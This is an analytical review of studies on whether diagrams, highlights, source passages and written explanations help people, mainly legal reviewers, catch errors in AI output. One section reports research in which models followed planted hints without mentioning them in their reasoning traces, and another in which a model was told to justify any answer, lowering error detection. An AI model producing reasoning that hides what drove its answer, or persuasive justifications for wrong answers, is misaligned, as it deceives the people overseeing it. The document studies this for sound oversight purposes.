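The diagrams did not improve judgements of the answer, but scores were already nearly perfect without them. Felder and colleagues attribute the high scores to easy questions. One, for example, required only adding 48 and half of 48, which people can do without reading a trace. The diagrams did not save a significant amount of time either, perhaps because clicking boxes open took as long as scrolling.

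Participants also estimated what share of the trace the model had spent checking its work. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with the diagrams, but the diagrams displayed the share on screen. In the arithmetic problem about clips, it was 65.3%, so a participant who read the figure and typed "65" would be out by exactly 0.3 points. The smaller error therefore shows that people can read a number from a chart, which is of little help in checking a lease.

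Hippo, a prototype that Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interactive Reasoning*, arranges the model's reasoning as a tree of topics that the user can also edit. After a study with 16 participants, Pang and colleagues reported that people could quickly spot and interrupt mistaken output. A lawyer with such a tool could delete step 2 from the lease trace and have the model continue from step 1. An answer of 30 days would suggest that step 2 had caused the error. The lawyer would still need to read clause 14 to know that 30 days was right.

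### Finding planted mistakes

The most favourable evidence for diagrams comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 undergraduates at two American universities to check solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions, each four to seven steps long, in one of four formats. Nine of the ten contained a mistake, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

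The baseline was ordinary text. Interactive text added coloured numbers, a summary of the problem in a side panel, and buttons to move through the solution one step at a time. The code format showed the steps as lines of a simple program. The graph format showed each quantity as a box, with arrows for the operations connecting them. The code and graph formats also had the colours and the side panel.

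| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures. The three did not differ significantly in the accuracy of judgements, so the study doesn't establish that a graph is better than well-presented text. Interactive text gained 7 percentage points over plain text, compared with 12 for the graph. The graph also came with colours, a summary panel and step-by-step buttons, which could account for some or all of its advantage. No two formats differed significantly in time taken. Zhou and colleagues print identical test statistics for judgements, step location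 and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures, so some of those figures are probably misprints.

A bigger problem is that nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected them all without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The researchers used this mix to cover nine kinds of mistake without tiring the students, and asking students to identify the wrong step does make blind rejection less attractive. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence of how often the displays made students doubt sound reasoning.

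In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured those false alarms. They recruited 50 people through classes at their university and used GPT-5 to answer problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats. Each format presented the reasoning as steps of text, not as a diagram. For example, one began with a plan and another divided the problem into smaller questions. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then planted one mistake in some of the traces.

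| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Planted mistake located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
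| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Participants raised the fewest false alarms and located mistakes most accurately with plain step-by-step text, but slightly more of them preferred the format with a plan. They most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating errors, yet it was also the format with which they most often flagged mistakes that weren't there. A law firm that chose a display by asking its lawyers which one they liked could therefore end up with one that makes their checking less accurate.

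The structure didn't make the important steps obvious either. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, and measured how much they agreed on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.11 for the template to 0.37 for the majority answer.

These rates rest on small numbers, and Lim and colleagues don't report significance tests for them. Each of the 50 participants saw each format once in the error task, so rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 false alarms in 26 correct traces and 5 in 24. The formats also differed in length and wording, because GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each. For the general-knowledge problems, the researchers planted mistakes in only two of the six formats, so participants weren't looking for quite the same mistakes in each. The poor result for plans is a reason to be wary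 of structured displays, but it is weak evidence about diagrams.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. A structured display might make people more suspicious in general, so that they reject more wrong statements and also more right ones. These invented rates show how much the result would then depend on the mix of right and wrong statements.

| | Plain text | Structured display |
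|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements rejected | 75% | 85% |
| Right statements rejected | 8% | 21% |
| Accuracy if 90% of statements are wrong | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy if 10% of statements are wrong | 90.3% | 79.6% |

The same display would look like a clear success in an experiment where most solutions are wrong, but a failure on a memo where most statements are right. Among 100 statements in such a memo, the reviewer would catch one more error and recheck about 12 more correct statements. That could still be worthwhile if the extra error was a wrong notice period. Zhou and colleagues didn't report the false-alarm rates that would show whether their displays worked this way.

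None of these studies establishes an effect on legal work. A student can check a maths solution by redoing the sum with the information in the problem, but to check step 2 of the lease trace, a reviewer has to open clause 14 and may also have to know whether a statute overrides it. The studies also compare ways of showing a trace, whereas Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, in *Explaining Too Much?*, compared showing a trace with showing none on law-school admission problems.

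### Does the trace match what the model did?

ReTrace diagrams the reasoning a model writes out, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that this text reflects the model's computation. If it doesn't, a better diagram only makes an inaccurate account easier to read. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it when the model uses it, or by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

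A researcher can plant a hint by asking the same question with and without a suggestion such as "A colleague thinks the notice period is 60 days." If the model answers 30 days without the hint and 60 with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The researcher then checks whether the trace mentions the colleague. Suppose the hint changes the answer for 60 leases and only 15 of those traces mention it. The other 45 traces omit something that affected the answer, and diagrams of those traces would omit it too.

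Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind. According to Du and colleagues' summary, models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in the trace.

But mentioning the hint isn't enough to show that the reasoning mattered. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 anecdotes whose writers, an online community felt strongly, had behaved badly. The model sided with the writer in 37% of cases without a hint, and in 95% when given a hint that the writer was not in the wrong.

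They then measured each step's importance, meaning how much it changed the share of continuations that reached the same answer. In the lease example, if 25 of 50 continuations reach "60 days" after step 1 and 49 of 50 after step 2, step 2 has an importance of 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the probability of reaching the answer by more than 0.1 in either direction. The share of responses to the anecdotes with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The hint had mostly determined the answer before the model wrote anything, so even a trace that openly discussed the hint may have had no effect on the result.

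A law firm could create the same situation by accident. If a partner's email in the file says that the tenant owes 60 days' notice, the model may settle on that figure immediately. It may then write several careful-looking steps about clause 14, and the diagram would show those steps in full.

The other approach is to alter the trace. A researcher could change step 2 to "clause 14 requires 45 days" and let the model continue. If it still answered 60, the answer probably didn't depend on that step, although the model might have recovered the original number from another part of the trace. Deletion tests on a lease have the same weakness when the notice period appears twice.

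Tests that remove steps from a model's reasoning have given results that seem to conflict. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half the steps barely affected performance. But *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which tested 14 models, found that many often wrote passages that people would struggle to read. When a model received only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell sharply. Both results could be right if only a few steps matter, including some that look like nonsense.

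That explanation fits what Du and colleagues found in mathematics. In responses from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was lower with it on. At that rate, a diagram with 100 boxes would have about two that clearly changed the outcome, and it's hard to guess which two. Du and colleagues trained models to predict from the text which steps were consequential, then looked at the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest. In responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential. In responses with right answers, only 8% to 16% were, even though the problems resembled those used in training.

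Wrong answers may be easier partly because the decisive step was often the one that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often invented the wrong answer at the end instead of building up to it. If legal traces work the same way, a reviewer who checks a diagram from left to right could find no error until the last box. These figures come from a very small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

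A reviewer couldn't decide what to check from importance alone, even if it were measured perfectly. Suppose the model correctly answers "30 days" and would do so from any point in the trace, because that answer was fixed at the start. The step that quotes clause 14 then has an importance of zero. Du and colleagues make the same point about logic problems, where a step can be necessary to the argument without adding to the probability of the answer. The reviewer should still check the quotation, because the advice to the tenant depends on it. A developer trying to find out why the model misreads leases would instead start with the steps that have the highest importance.

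Training can also make traces harder to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) trained models on question-answering examples with several kinds of trace. The wordy traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the best performance, but 100 participants rated them the least interpretable, at 3.39 out of 5, and rated the mental effort of reading them at 4.59 out of 5. Traces that broke the problem into simple parts were significantly easier to interpret, but models trained on them answered less accurately.

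In a separate test, Bhambri and colleagues trained models on traces they knew to be correct or incorrect, each paired with the correct final answer. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on incorrect traces didn't necessarily make the answers worse. This is a problem for a reviewer who hopes to judge an answer by checking the steps, because a model trained this way can write a sound trace and a wrong answer, or a flawed trace and a right answer.

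Bhambri and colleagues recommend designing the traces that users see separately from the ones used in training. For the lease, the model could reason in whatever form works best, and a tool could then write three clear steps for the reviewer. Those steps would be much easier to draw, but they would be a new description of the model's reasoning. Someone would have to test whether they matched that reasoning before a reviewer could treat the diagram as a record of where "60 days" came from.

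## Do highlights make legal reviewers faster or more accurate?

Highlights saved people roughly 30% to 44% of their time in two experiments with court complaints. Neither experiment tested whether people caught more of the model's mistakes. A study of domain-name disputes found no clear gain in speed or accuracy. A study of contracts counted missed errors and found no reliable improvement with highlights.

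### Two editors at Thomson Reuters

Norkute and colleagues tested their attention shading on two of the editors who check machine-written case summaries at Thomson Reuters. Both were trained lawyers who had used the editorial system for more than ten years and the machine-written summaries for about six months. For each case, they saw the summary beside the full complaint, corrected the summary if necessary, and pressed a submit button. Software timed each review from when the page appeared. The editors didn't know they were being timed, though the researchers had told them the software would collect diagnostic data.

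In the first round, each editor reviewed 11 cases with attention shading and 11 without. The two editors had the sets swapped, so the researchers timed each of the 22 cases once with shading and once without. The median time was 148 seconds without shading and 83 seconds with it.

Norkute and colleagues report this as a saving of 37%, while Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, give 44% for the same experiment. Both figures are correct. The 44% compares the two medians:

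(147.95 − 82.89) / 147.95 = 44%

Norkute and colleagues got 37% by calculating the saving for each case and then taking the median. Three invented cases show how the two methods can give different results.

| Case | Without highlights | With highlights | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 33% |
| B | 150 seconds | 110 seconds | 27% |
| C | 200 seconds | 75 seconds | 63% |
| Median | 150 seconds | 75 seconds | 33% |

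The median time falls by half, but the median saving per case is only 37%. The second figure is better for an employer who wants to know what to expect on a typical case, because it compares the times for the same case.

Three weeks later, the same editors tried highlights based on matching text. Software picked out the sentences in the complaint that shared the most word pairs with the summary and shaded them all in the same blue. These highlights barely changed the median time, which was 118 seconds with them and 120 without.

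| Median seconds per case | Editor 1 | Editor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, no highlights | 131.7 | 170.7 |
| Round 1, attention shading | 73.3 | 83.5 |
| Round 2, no highlights | 72.2 | 128.0 |
| Round 2, matching-text highlights | 117.0 | 129.5 |

In round 2, Editor 1 worked as fast without highlights as with attention shading in round 1. The round 2 cases were different, but on average only about a page and a half shorter than those Editor 1 had reviewed unaided in round 1. An editor's unaided speed can therefore vary by as much as the whole effect of the shading. However, practice during the session can't explain why Editor 1 was faster with shading in round 1, because the shaded cases came first. Attention shading probably did help these two editors, but how much time it saved is very uncertain.

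Nobody scored the edited summaries, so the faster reviews could have been worse. In an earlier blind test, editors had judged about 75% of the model's summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of editor-written ones. At that rate, five or six of the 22 summaries in the first round would have needed more than minor edits. With so few flawed summaries, the researchers would have been unlikely to detect a difference between the two conditions, even if they had checked whether the editors fixed them.

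The interviews suggest that shading could both help and harm error detection. One summary described a car accident, but the case was really about insurance. The editor noticed the error with the help of the shaded passages, which were mostly the right ones even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The editors also used lightly shaded passages to add details the summary had left out.

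A more worrying comment came from an editor who saw light shading throughout a complaint but no mention of injuries, and felt confident that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". The editor treated the model's attention as a substitute for searching the text. The shading stopped after the first 4,800 words, so it would have missed any injuries described later.

Both editors agreed that they trusted the summaries when they had attention shading, but were neutral when they had matching-text highlights. With the matching-text highlights, one editor sometimes spent extra time checking that the single highlighted section was the right one. Norkute and colleagues consider the lower trust a likely reason for the slower work. They may be right, but some of the extra time could have gone into checks that a reviewer should make.

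### A larger trial with law students

Between January and April 2022, Nielsen and colleagues tested the same summarising model and attention shading on 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints, one each about race discrimination at work, a dispute within a company, and debt collection. Software randomly assigned each student to one of four groups: no AI help, a one-sentence summary, highlights, or both.

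The students could consult the complaint while answering multiple-choice questions, such as in which state a debt collector had an address for service. They also rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. They had no time limit, and each received $20 regardless of speed or accuracy.

Students with no AI help took an average of 1,338 seconds to get through the three complaints. Those with highlights alone took 941 seconds, 30% less, saving a little over two minutes per complaint. A summary alone did not save a significant amount of time.

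Adding a summary to the highlights seems to have reduced the time saved, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference between highlights alone and highlights with a summary reached only p < 0.1, so a gap at least that large could arise by chance in up to one in ten such experiments even if the summary had no effect. Reading the extra sentence can't have taken long, so perhaps some students also compared it with the complaint, although their task didn't require it.

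All four groups averaged between 85.4% and 87.7% accuracy on the questions. Nielsen and colleagues tested whether the highest and lowest groups were equivalent, counting any difference smaller than half a standard deviation (about 7 percentage points, given the spread of scores they report) as unimportant. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large loss of accuracy, but it could well have missed a fall from 87% to 82%.

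The groups also gave similar ratings of the plaintiffs' chances, wrote explanations of similar length and complexity, and were about equally likely to scroll to the end of a complaint. These are reasonable signs that the students with highlights weren't simply rushing. However, a student can scroll to the end without reading the text, and a long explanation can be wrong.

The students weren't asked to check the model's output, which is the trial's main limitation for anyone who does that work. Nielsen and colleagues also used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated publishable. Of 100 randomly selected complaints, 58 met this standard, and the 42 left out included those with the most to correct. A student could therefore have trusted every summary without doing worse. The trial shows that highlights can speed up reading for facts, but it could not test whether they help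 reviewers find errors.

Nielsen and colleagues registered the experiment in advance but did not predict which group would do best, and they label the pairwise comparisons of time as post hoc, meaning not specified beforehand. Four groups give six possible pairs, which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. The main comparison was significant at p < 0.01, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but a new trial in which researchers predicted the result beforehand would be more convincing.

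Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the model and would benefit if highlights proved useful. One of the two was Norkute, so the experiment is not a fully independent confirmation of the earlier result. ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, paid for the experiment under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers could publish whatever they found.

### Why the highlights saved time

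Nielsen and colleagues doubt that the highlights saved time by pointing students to the answers, because students with highlights did no better than those without on questions whose answers were in highlighted text. The two groups also chose similar wrong answers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The students had unlimited time and usually found the right answer, so highlighting it would more likely save time than raise accuracy. A better test would compare how long students took to answer questions with and without highlighted answers. The software recorded the time of every answer, so the data could allow this comparison, but the test that Nielsen and colleagues describe compares only accuracy.

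The study also examined whether highlights made students overconfident. In the exit survey, 68 of the students rated how well they thought they had done. Average ratings ranged from 3.5 out of 5 with no AI help to 4.1 with both highlights and a summary, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only about 17 students in each of the four groups, the survey was too small to rule out a moderate rise in confidence.

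They suggest that students kept working until they knew they had found the relevant text, and that highlights shortened this search. If so, students on a tight deadline should answer more accurately with highlights, because they would get through more of the search before time ran out. This is plausible for questions with an answer in the document, but it may not apply to a missing clause, since a reviewer looking for something that isn't there gets no signal that the search is over.

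In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) had already looked at how the students read. Every second, software recorded the first and last lines visible on each student's screen. The researchers then compared students who had only a summary with those who also had highlights.

Both groups divided their reading time across each complaint in almost the same way. The cumulative share of time spent up to any point in a complaint never differed between the groups by more than about 4 percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that students didn't skip the unhighlighted parts, but it also makes the time saving harder to explain. If highlights had sent students straight to the answers, the passages containing them should have taken up a larger share of reading time.

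The method has two weaknesses. A screen holds many lines, so the software couldn't tell whether a student was reading the dark words or the pale ones around them. The analysis also leaves out the fastest group, the students who had highlights without a summary, so it would miss any change in how they read.

In the company dispute, students with highlights seemed to move through the complaint at a steadier pace. The published test gives this result a very small p-value, but its test statistic is far larger than any comparison of 206 people could produce. The test must have treated many observations from each student as independent, which overstates the evidence that the difference was not due to chance. The result held when the researchers left out one student at a time, so no single student was responsible for it. The researchers found no measurable pattern of this kind in the other two complaints.

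### Legal studies that found no gain

In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to predict decisions in disputes over internet domain names, and shaded the case text according to the network's attention weights. To win such a dispute, a trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the other side has no legitimate interest in it, and that the other side registered and used it in bad faith.

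The network could predict decisions, but in a test with 61 people, the shading did not demonstrably improve their speed or accuracy. The test may have been too small to detect a slight effect, but it does show that a working model and a heat map of its attention don't guarantee a saving like the one at Thomson Reuters.

Branting and colleagues also tried a different kind of explanation. Annotators label the findings in a sample of decisions with legal reasons, such as that the complainant owns the trademark, and software finds similar passages in other cases. This would show a reviewer why a passage might matter, which dark shading does not.

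The contract study comes closest to a reviewer's job, because its participants had to decide whether to agree with a model that was sometimes wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, recruited people with degrees in administration and law who worked in legal roles. They gave each person up to six non-disclosure agreements, each with a statement about its contents. The person had seven minutes to decide whether the agreement supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention the point.

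The model was Flan-T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned for this task. It mislabelled 11% of the statements in the test data. In the highlight condition, people answered once, then saw the agreement with the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of words shaded, and answered again. The scores came from gradients, not attention weights.

The study had five groups, each with 35 to 40 responses and different conditions. The second group had an invented role as a paralegal, a record of supposed past mistakes and a "don't know" option. The third group had these too, and was also told after each answer whether it was right. The fourth and fifth groups had all of this plus an explanation. For the fifth group, the explanation was three similar contracts from the training data that had most influenced the model.

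| What people had | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Points behind the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | 76.0% | 28.1% | 17.0 |
| Role, record and "don't know" option added | 77.3% | 14.3% | 18.5 |
| Feedback added | 84.2% | 26.9% | 10.7 |
| Highlights added | 87.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
| Training examples instead of highlights | 86.3% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

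The last column shows F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. In every condition, people with the model's help scored lower than the model alone, so they would have done better by accepting all its predictions, although they would then have caught none of its errors.

Compared with feedback alone, highlights were associated with slightly better results when the model was right and much worse results when it was wrong, as one would expect if highlights made people more willing to agree with the model. But the model was wrong so rarely that the accuracy rates in those cases, 26.9% and 14.8%, would fit 7 correct answers out of 26 and 4 out of 27. A difference of three answers could easily be luck, and the second group had an equally low rate without highlights.

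Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also recorded how people changed their answers after seeing the highlights.

| Before the highlights | Cases | Change after the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person wrong | 46 | 11 became right |
| Model wrong, person right | 8 | 3 became wrong |
| Both right | 323 | 15 became wrong |

There were 11 corrections and 18 new mistakes, excluding cases where both were wrong at first. No group answered twice without an explanation in between, so some people might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. Still, if highlights really helped people judge these statements, corrections should have outnumbered new mistakes.

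A smaller follow-up gave 43 people only statements the model had mislabelled, and warned them that it was probably wrong. Participants said the highlights most often helped them find the relevant part of the agreement, even though the model's conclusion was wrong. The Thomson Reuters editor who spotted the insurance case had the same experience. Similarly, if the model wrote "60 days" while shading clause 14 of the lease, the shading would help a reviewer who read the clause and didn't take the shading as confirmation of the answer.

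The follow-up also exposed a problem with the answer key. One of the researchers reviewed 29 of the statements and changed the official answer in 11, which raised the participants' score on those 29 from 35 to 79. The researcher also saw the participants' reasons, which could have biased the review in their favour. Even so, some of the errors that people seemed to miss in the main study were probably not errors, so its error-detection rates may be too low.

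In another test, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked language models to pick out Flan-T5's wrong predictions, with and without the highlights. The highlights didn't help here either. Llama-2-13B found 10% of the wrong predictions without them and 5% with them, and GPT-4o found 17.5% without them and 15% with them. These results give some reason to doubt that the highlights contained an easily readable sign that Flan-T5 was wrong. They don't show that highlights do harm, because the differences are only one or two predictions each.

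### Feeling helped and being helped

Some researchers asked people how confident or helped they felt, which is much cheaper than planting errors and counting how many people find.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies*, Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022) surveyed 138 people with legal backgrounds about A.I.A.Co., an Italian prototype that suggests how much a court should reduce a business tenant's rent after a lockdown. In one of their invented cases, a tenant who ran sports facilities in Bari paid €5,600 a month and had lost 85% of his income for nine months.

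The prototype is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, not a language model. The researchers trained it on 557 invented cases for which a panel of 30 judges had chosen a reduction. They then scored each fact using SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Participants saw the three highest-scoring facts instead of shading over a document, and rated their confidence in the suggested reduction before and after seeing them.

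Judges' confidence rose markedly, but some other groups' confidence hardly changed. Each participant assessed a single case, so the survey can't show whether confidence rose more for good predictions than for bad ones. A judge who became more confident in a bad prediction would count as a success. On average, the random forest's predictions differed from the judges' figures by about 11 percentage points, which would be roughly €600 a month for the tenant in Bari.

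People can also dislike highlights. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as randomised trial or systematic review, with help from XLNet, a transformer model. They saw the model's attention weights over each abstract as background shading, as darker or lighter text, or as bars under the words. The reported average ratings for the highlighted words ranged from about 1.6 to 2.6 out of 5. The experts rated the model's estimated probability of being right above 4.

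The experts generally preferred shading to bars, even though people can usually compare bar lengths more precisely than shades of a colour. They reported less mental effort with background shading than with plain text, but thought they had performed better with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues report these opinions but not how often the experts classified the articles correctly, so it is impossible to tell which impression was right.

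Document length and model accuracy may explain the contrast with the Thomson Reuters editors, who found attention shading useful and enjoyable. An abstract takes a minute or two to read, so a heat map saves little searching, whereas the complaints the editors worked with averaged about 16 pages. XLNet also scored 97 out of 100 on the classification task, so its probability was a good guide and the experts had few mistakes to look for.

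### Why the results differ

Outside law, one experiment found that highlights helped people reject a model's mistakes. In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021), 200 crowd workers were shown plot summaries of films that software had assigned to two or three genres, and had to say whether all the genres were right. They did this with no explanation, with the software's confidence in each genre, with highlighted sentences, and with both.

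Both kinds of explanation improved the workers' performance. Highlighting did more to help them reject films that didn't belong, and people with explanations did better than the software alone or people without help. A legal publisher would hope for this result, so it matters what was different here.

The software was much simpler than a language model. It used logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight for each genre and adds the weights up. To shade a sentence, Qu and colleagues ran the same software on that sentence alone and rescaled the probability:

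shade = max(0, P(genre | sentence) − 0.5) / 0.5

A sentence with a probability of 0.8 would get a shade of 0.6, and one below 0.5 would get none. Because the words contribute separately, the shading reflects the calculation that produced the label more closely than attention weights usually do.

The workers could also click on one genre at a time to see the evidence for it. If the software labelled a children's comedy as both comedy and horror, for example, clicking on "horror" might highlight a single sentence about a haunted house, and most people would see that this isn't enough. The averaged shading at Thomson Reuters didn't show the evidence for each label separately.

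The software also made frequent mistakes. Its F1 scores were between 0.51 and 0.75 for 12 of the 16 genres and lower for the rest. A film had to fit every genre on its list, which made errors more likely. If two labels were each independently right 70% of the time, both would be right only 49% of the time. Workers therefore had many errors to reject, so a display that made them more suspicious would have done well.

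| Study | Task | People | Model | Result with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norkute and colleagues | Correct summaries of long complaints | 2 legal editors | Pointer-generator network | Faster with attention shading, accuracy not scored |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Answer questions about complaints | 206 law students | Same network | Faster, similar accuracy |
| Branting and colleagues | Domain-name disputes | 61 people | Attention network | No demonstrable gain |
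| Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | Check statements against contracts | 35–40 responses per condition, from legal workers | Flan-T5-3B | No reliable gain |
| Carvallo and colleagues | Sort medical articles | 5 medical experts | XLNet | Low ratings for helpfulness |
| Qu and colleagues | Check film genres | 200 crowd workers | Logistic regression | More wrong labels rejected |

Differences in the task probably explain most of the disagreement. Highlights saved time when people had to find something in a long document, and they can help with that even if they explain the model poorly. With the contracts, people had to find the clause and then decide whether an exception applied or whether silence on a point counted as a contradiction, and highlights can't settle either question.

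Differences in the participants' expertise could also matter. The Thomson Reuters editors had years of practice with the same kind of complaint and knew what a good summary should contain, so they could probably dismiss a misleading highlight quickly, but a law student might not. Crowd workers need no training to recognise a horror film, but people without legal training could easily accept a highlighted clause that merely sounds relevant.

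An experiment can detect whether highlights affect how many errors reviewers miss only if the model makes enough errors. The attorneys found no summary in the student trial bad enough to reject, so highlights could not increase or reduce the number of missed errors. The contract experiment had only about 20 to 30 wrong predictions in each condition. The film experiment had plenty of errors, but its text and judgements were very different from those in legal work.

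None of these experiments tested a current general-purpose language model. Only the Thomson Reuters network wrote legal text; the other models chose labels or predicted a number. In the student trial, each of the network's summaries was one sentence with roughly one allegation, so one heat map over the complaint could reasonably cover the whole summary. With a longer memo, opening a separate map for each statement could use up the time saved.

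## Do source passages and written explanations help reviewers catch errors?

In one experiment, people who checked answers against short source passages caught about as many errors as people who had the full text, and worked faster. People who read a model's explanation instead caught about half as many. Experiments with other explanations and reasoning traces have found smaller or less certain effects. None of these experiments tested lawyers checking legal documents.

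*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) points out that much research on explanations assumes people will catch a model's mistake more easily in its explanation than in its answer alone. In the lease example, a reviewer who sees only "60 days" has little reason to object. If the tool adds "because tenancies usually need 60 days' notice", the reviewer might notice that the reason isn't specific to this lease and open clause 14, or might find it convincing and move on. To find out which happens more often, researchers have to count separately the right and wrong answers that reviewers accept.

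### Passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, studied a task like document review in litigation, where software fills a table with details from many documents and a person checks the entries. They gave 162 members of the US public three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants judged five answers from a model, such as the location of a study or its main finding.

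About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had told the model to write plausible false ones. One article described an experiment in which people left food out for predators of the capercaillie, a Scottish bird. The correct answer was that nest predation fell from 53% to 22%, while the false one was that breeding success rose by 35%.

One group could open and search the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

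| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| All judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Trust in the model's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

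The top two rows are approximate. They follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

share of wrong answers rejected = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.405, or about 41%.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the fall in error detection was large and statistically significant. Participants with explanations were as confident in their judgements as the others.

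The signal-detection measure d′ is about 1.97 for the full article, 1.87 for the passages and 1.83 for the explanations. By this rough calculation, the explanations hardly changed how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but made them much more willing to accept both.

Suppose the same rates held for a memo in which 10 of 100 statements are wrong. Reviewers with explanations would judge 92% of the statements correctly, compared with 89% for reviewers with the full text and 84% for those with passages. A law firm that measured only accuracy would choose the explanations, even though reviewers with them would miss about six of the ten errors and reviewers with passages would miss about two.

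The explanation group had an unusually hard task, though. The instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had told that model to justify whatever answer it received. It still explained why some wrong answers were wrong, which may account for some of the errors that participants caught. These participants also couldn't open the article, so the experiment shows what happens when an explanation replaces the source, but not what happens when a reviewer has both.

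The search chose passages by their similarity to the model's answer, so when the answer was wrong, it favoured text that resembled the mistake. Participants still rejected most of the wrong answers, perhaps because they rejected anything the passages didn't clearly confirm. This would also explain why they rejected more of the right answers.

When the answer was a short fact, such as a study's location, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. When it was a list or summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The pattern makes sense, because three paragraphs can easily contain a notice period but may not contain every condition on which a tenant gets a deposit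 back.

### Adding sources to an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. They counted any supporting detail as an explanation, whether or not it described how the model had reached the answer.

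Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This is better evidence for sources than the Australian study provides, because the two rates moved in opposite directions, which means sources improved people's judgement rather than just changing how willing they were to agree.

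People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A reviewer who read that clause 14 requires 30 days' notice and, two lines later, that the tenant must give 60 days would have good reason to check. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being easier.

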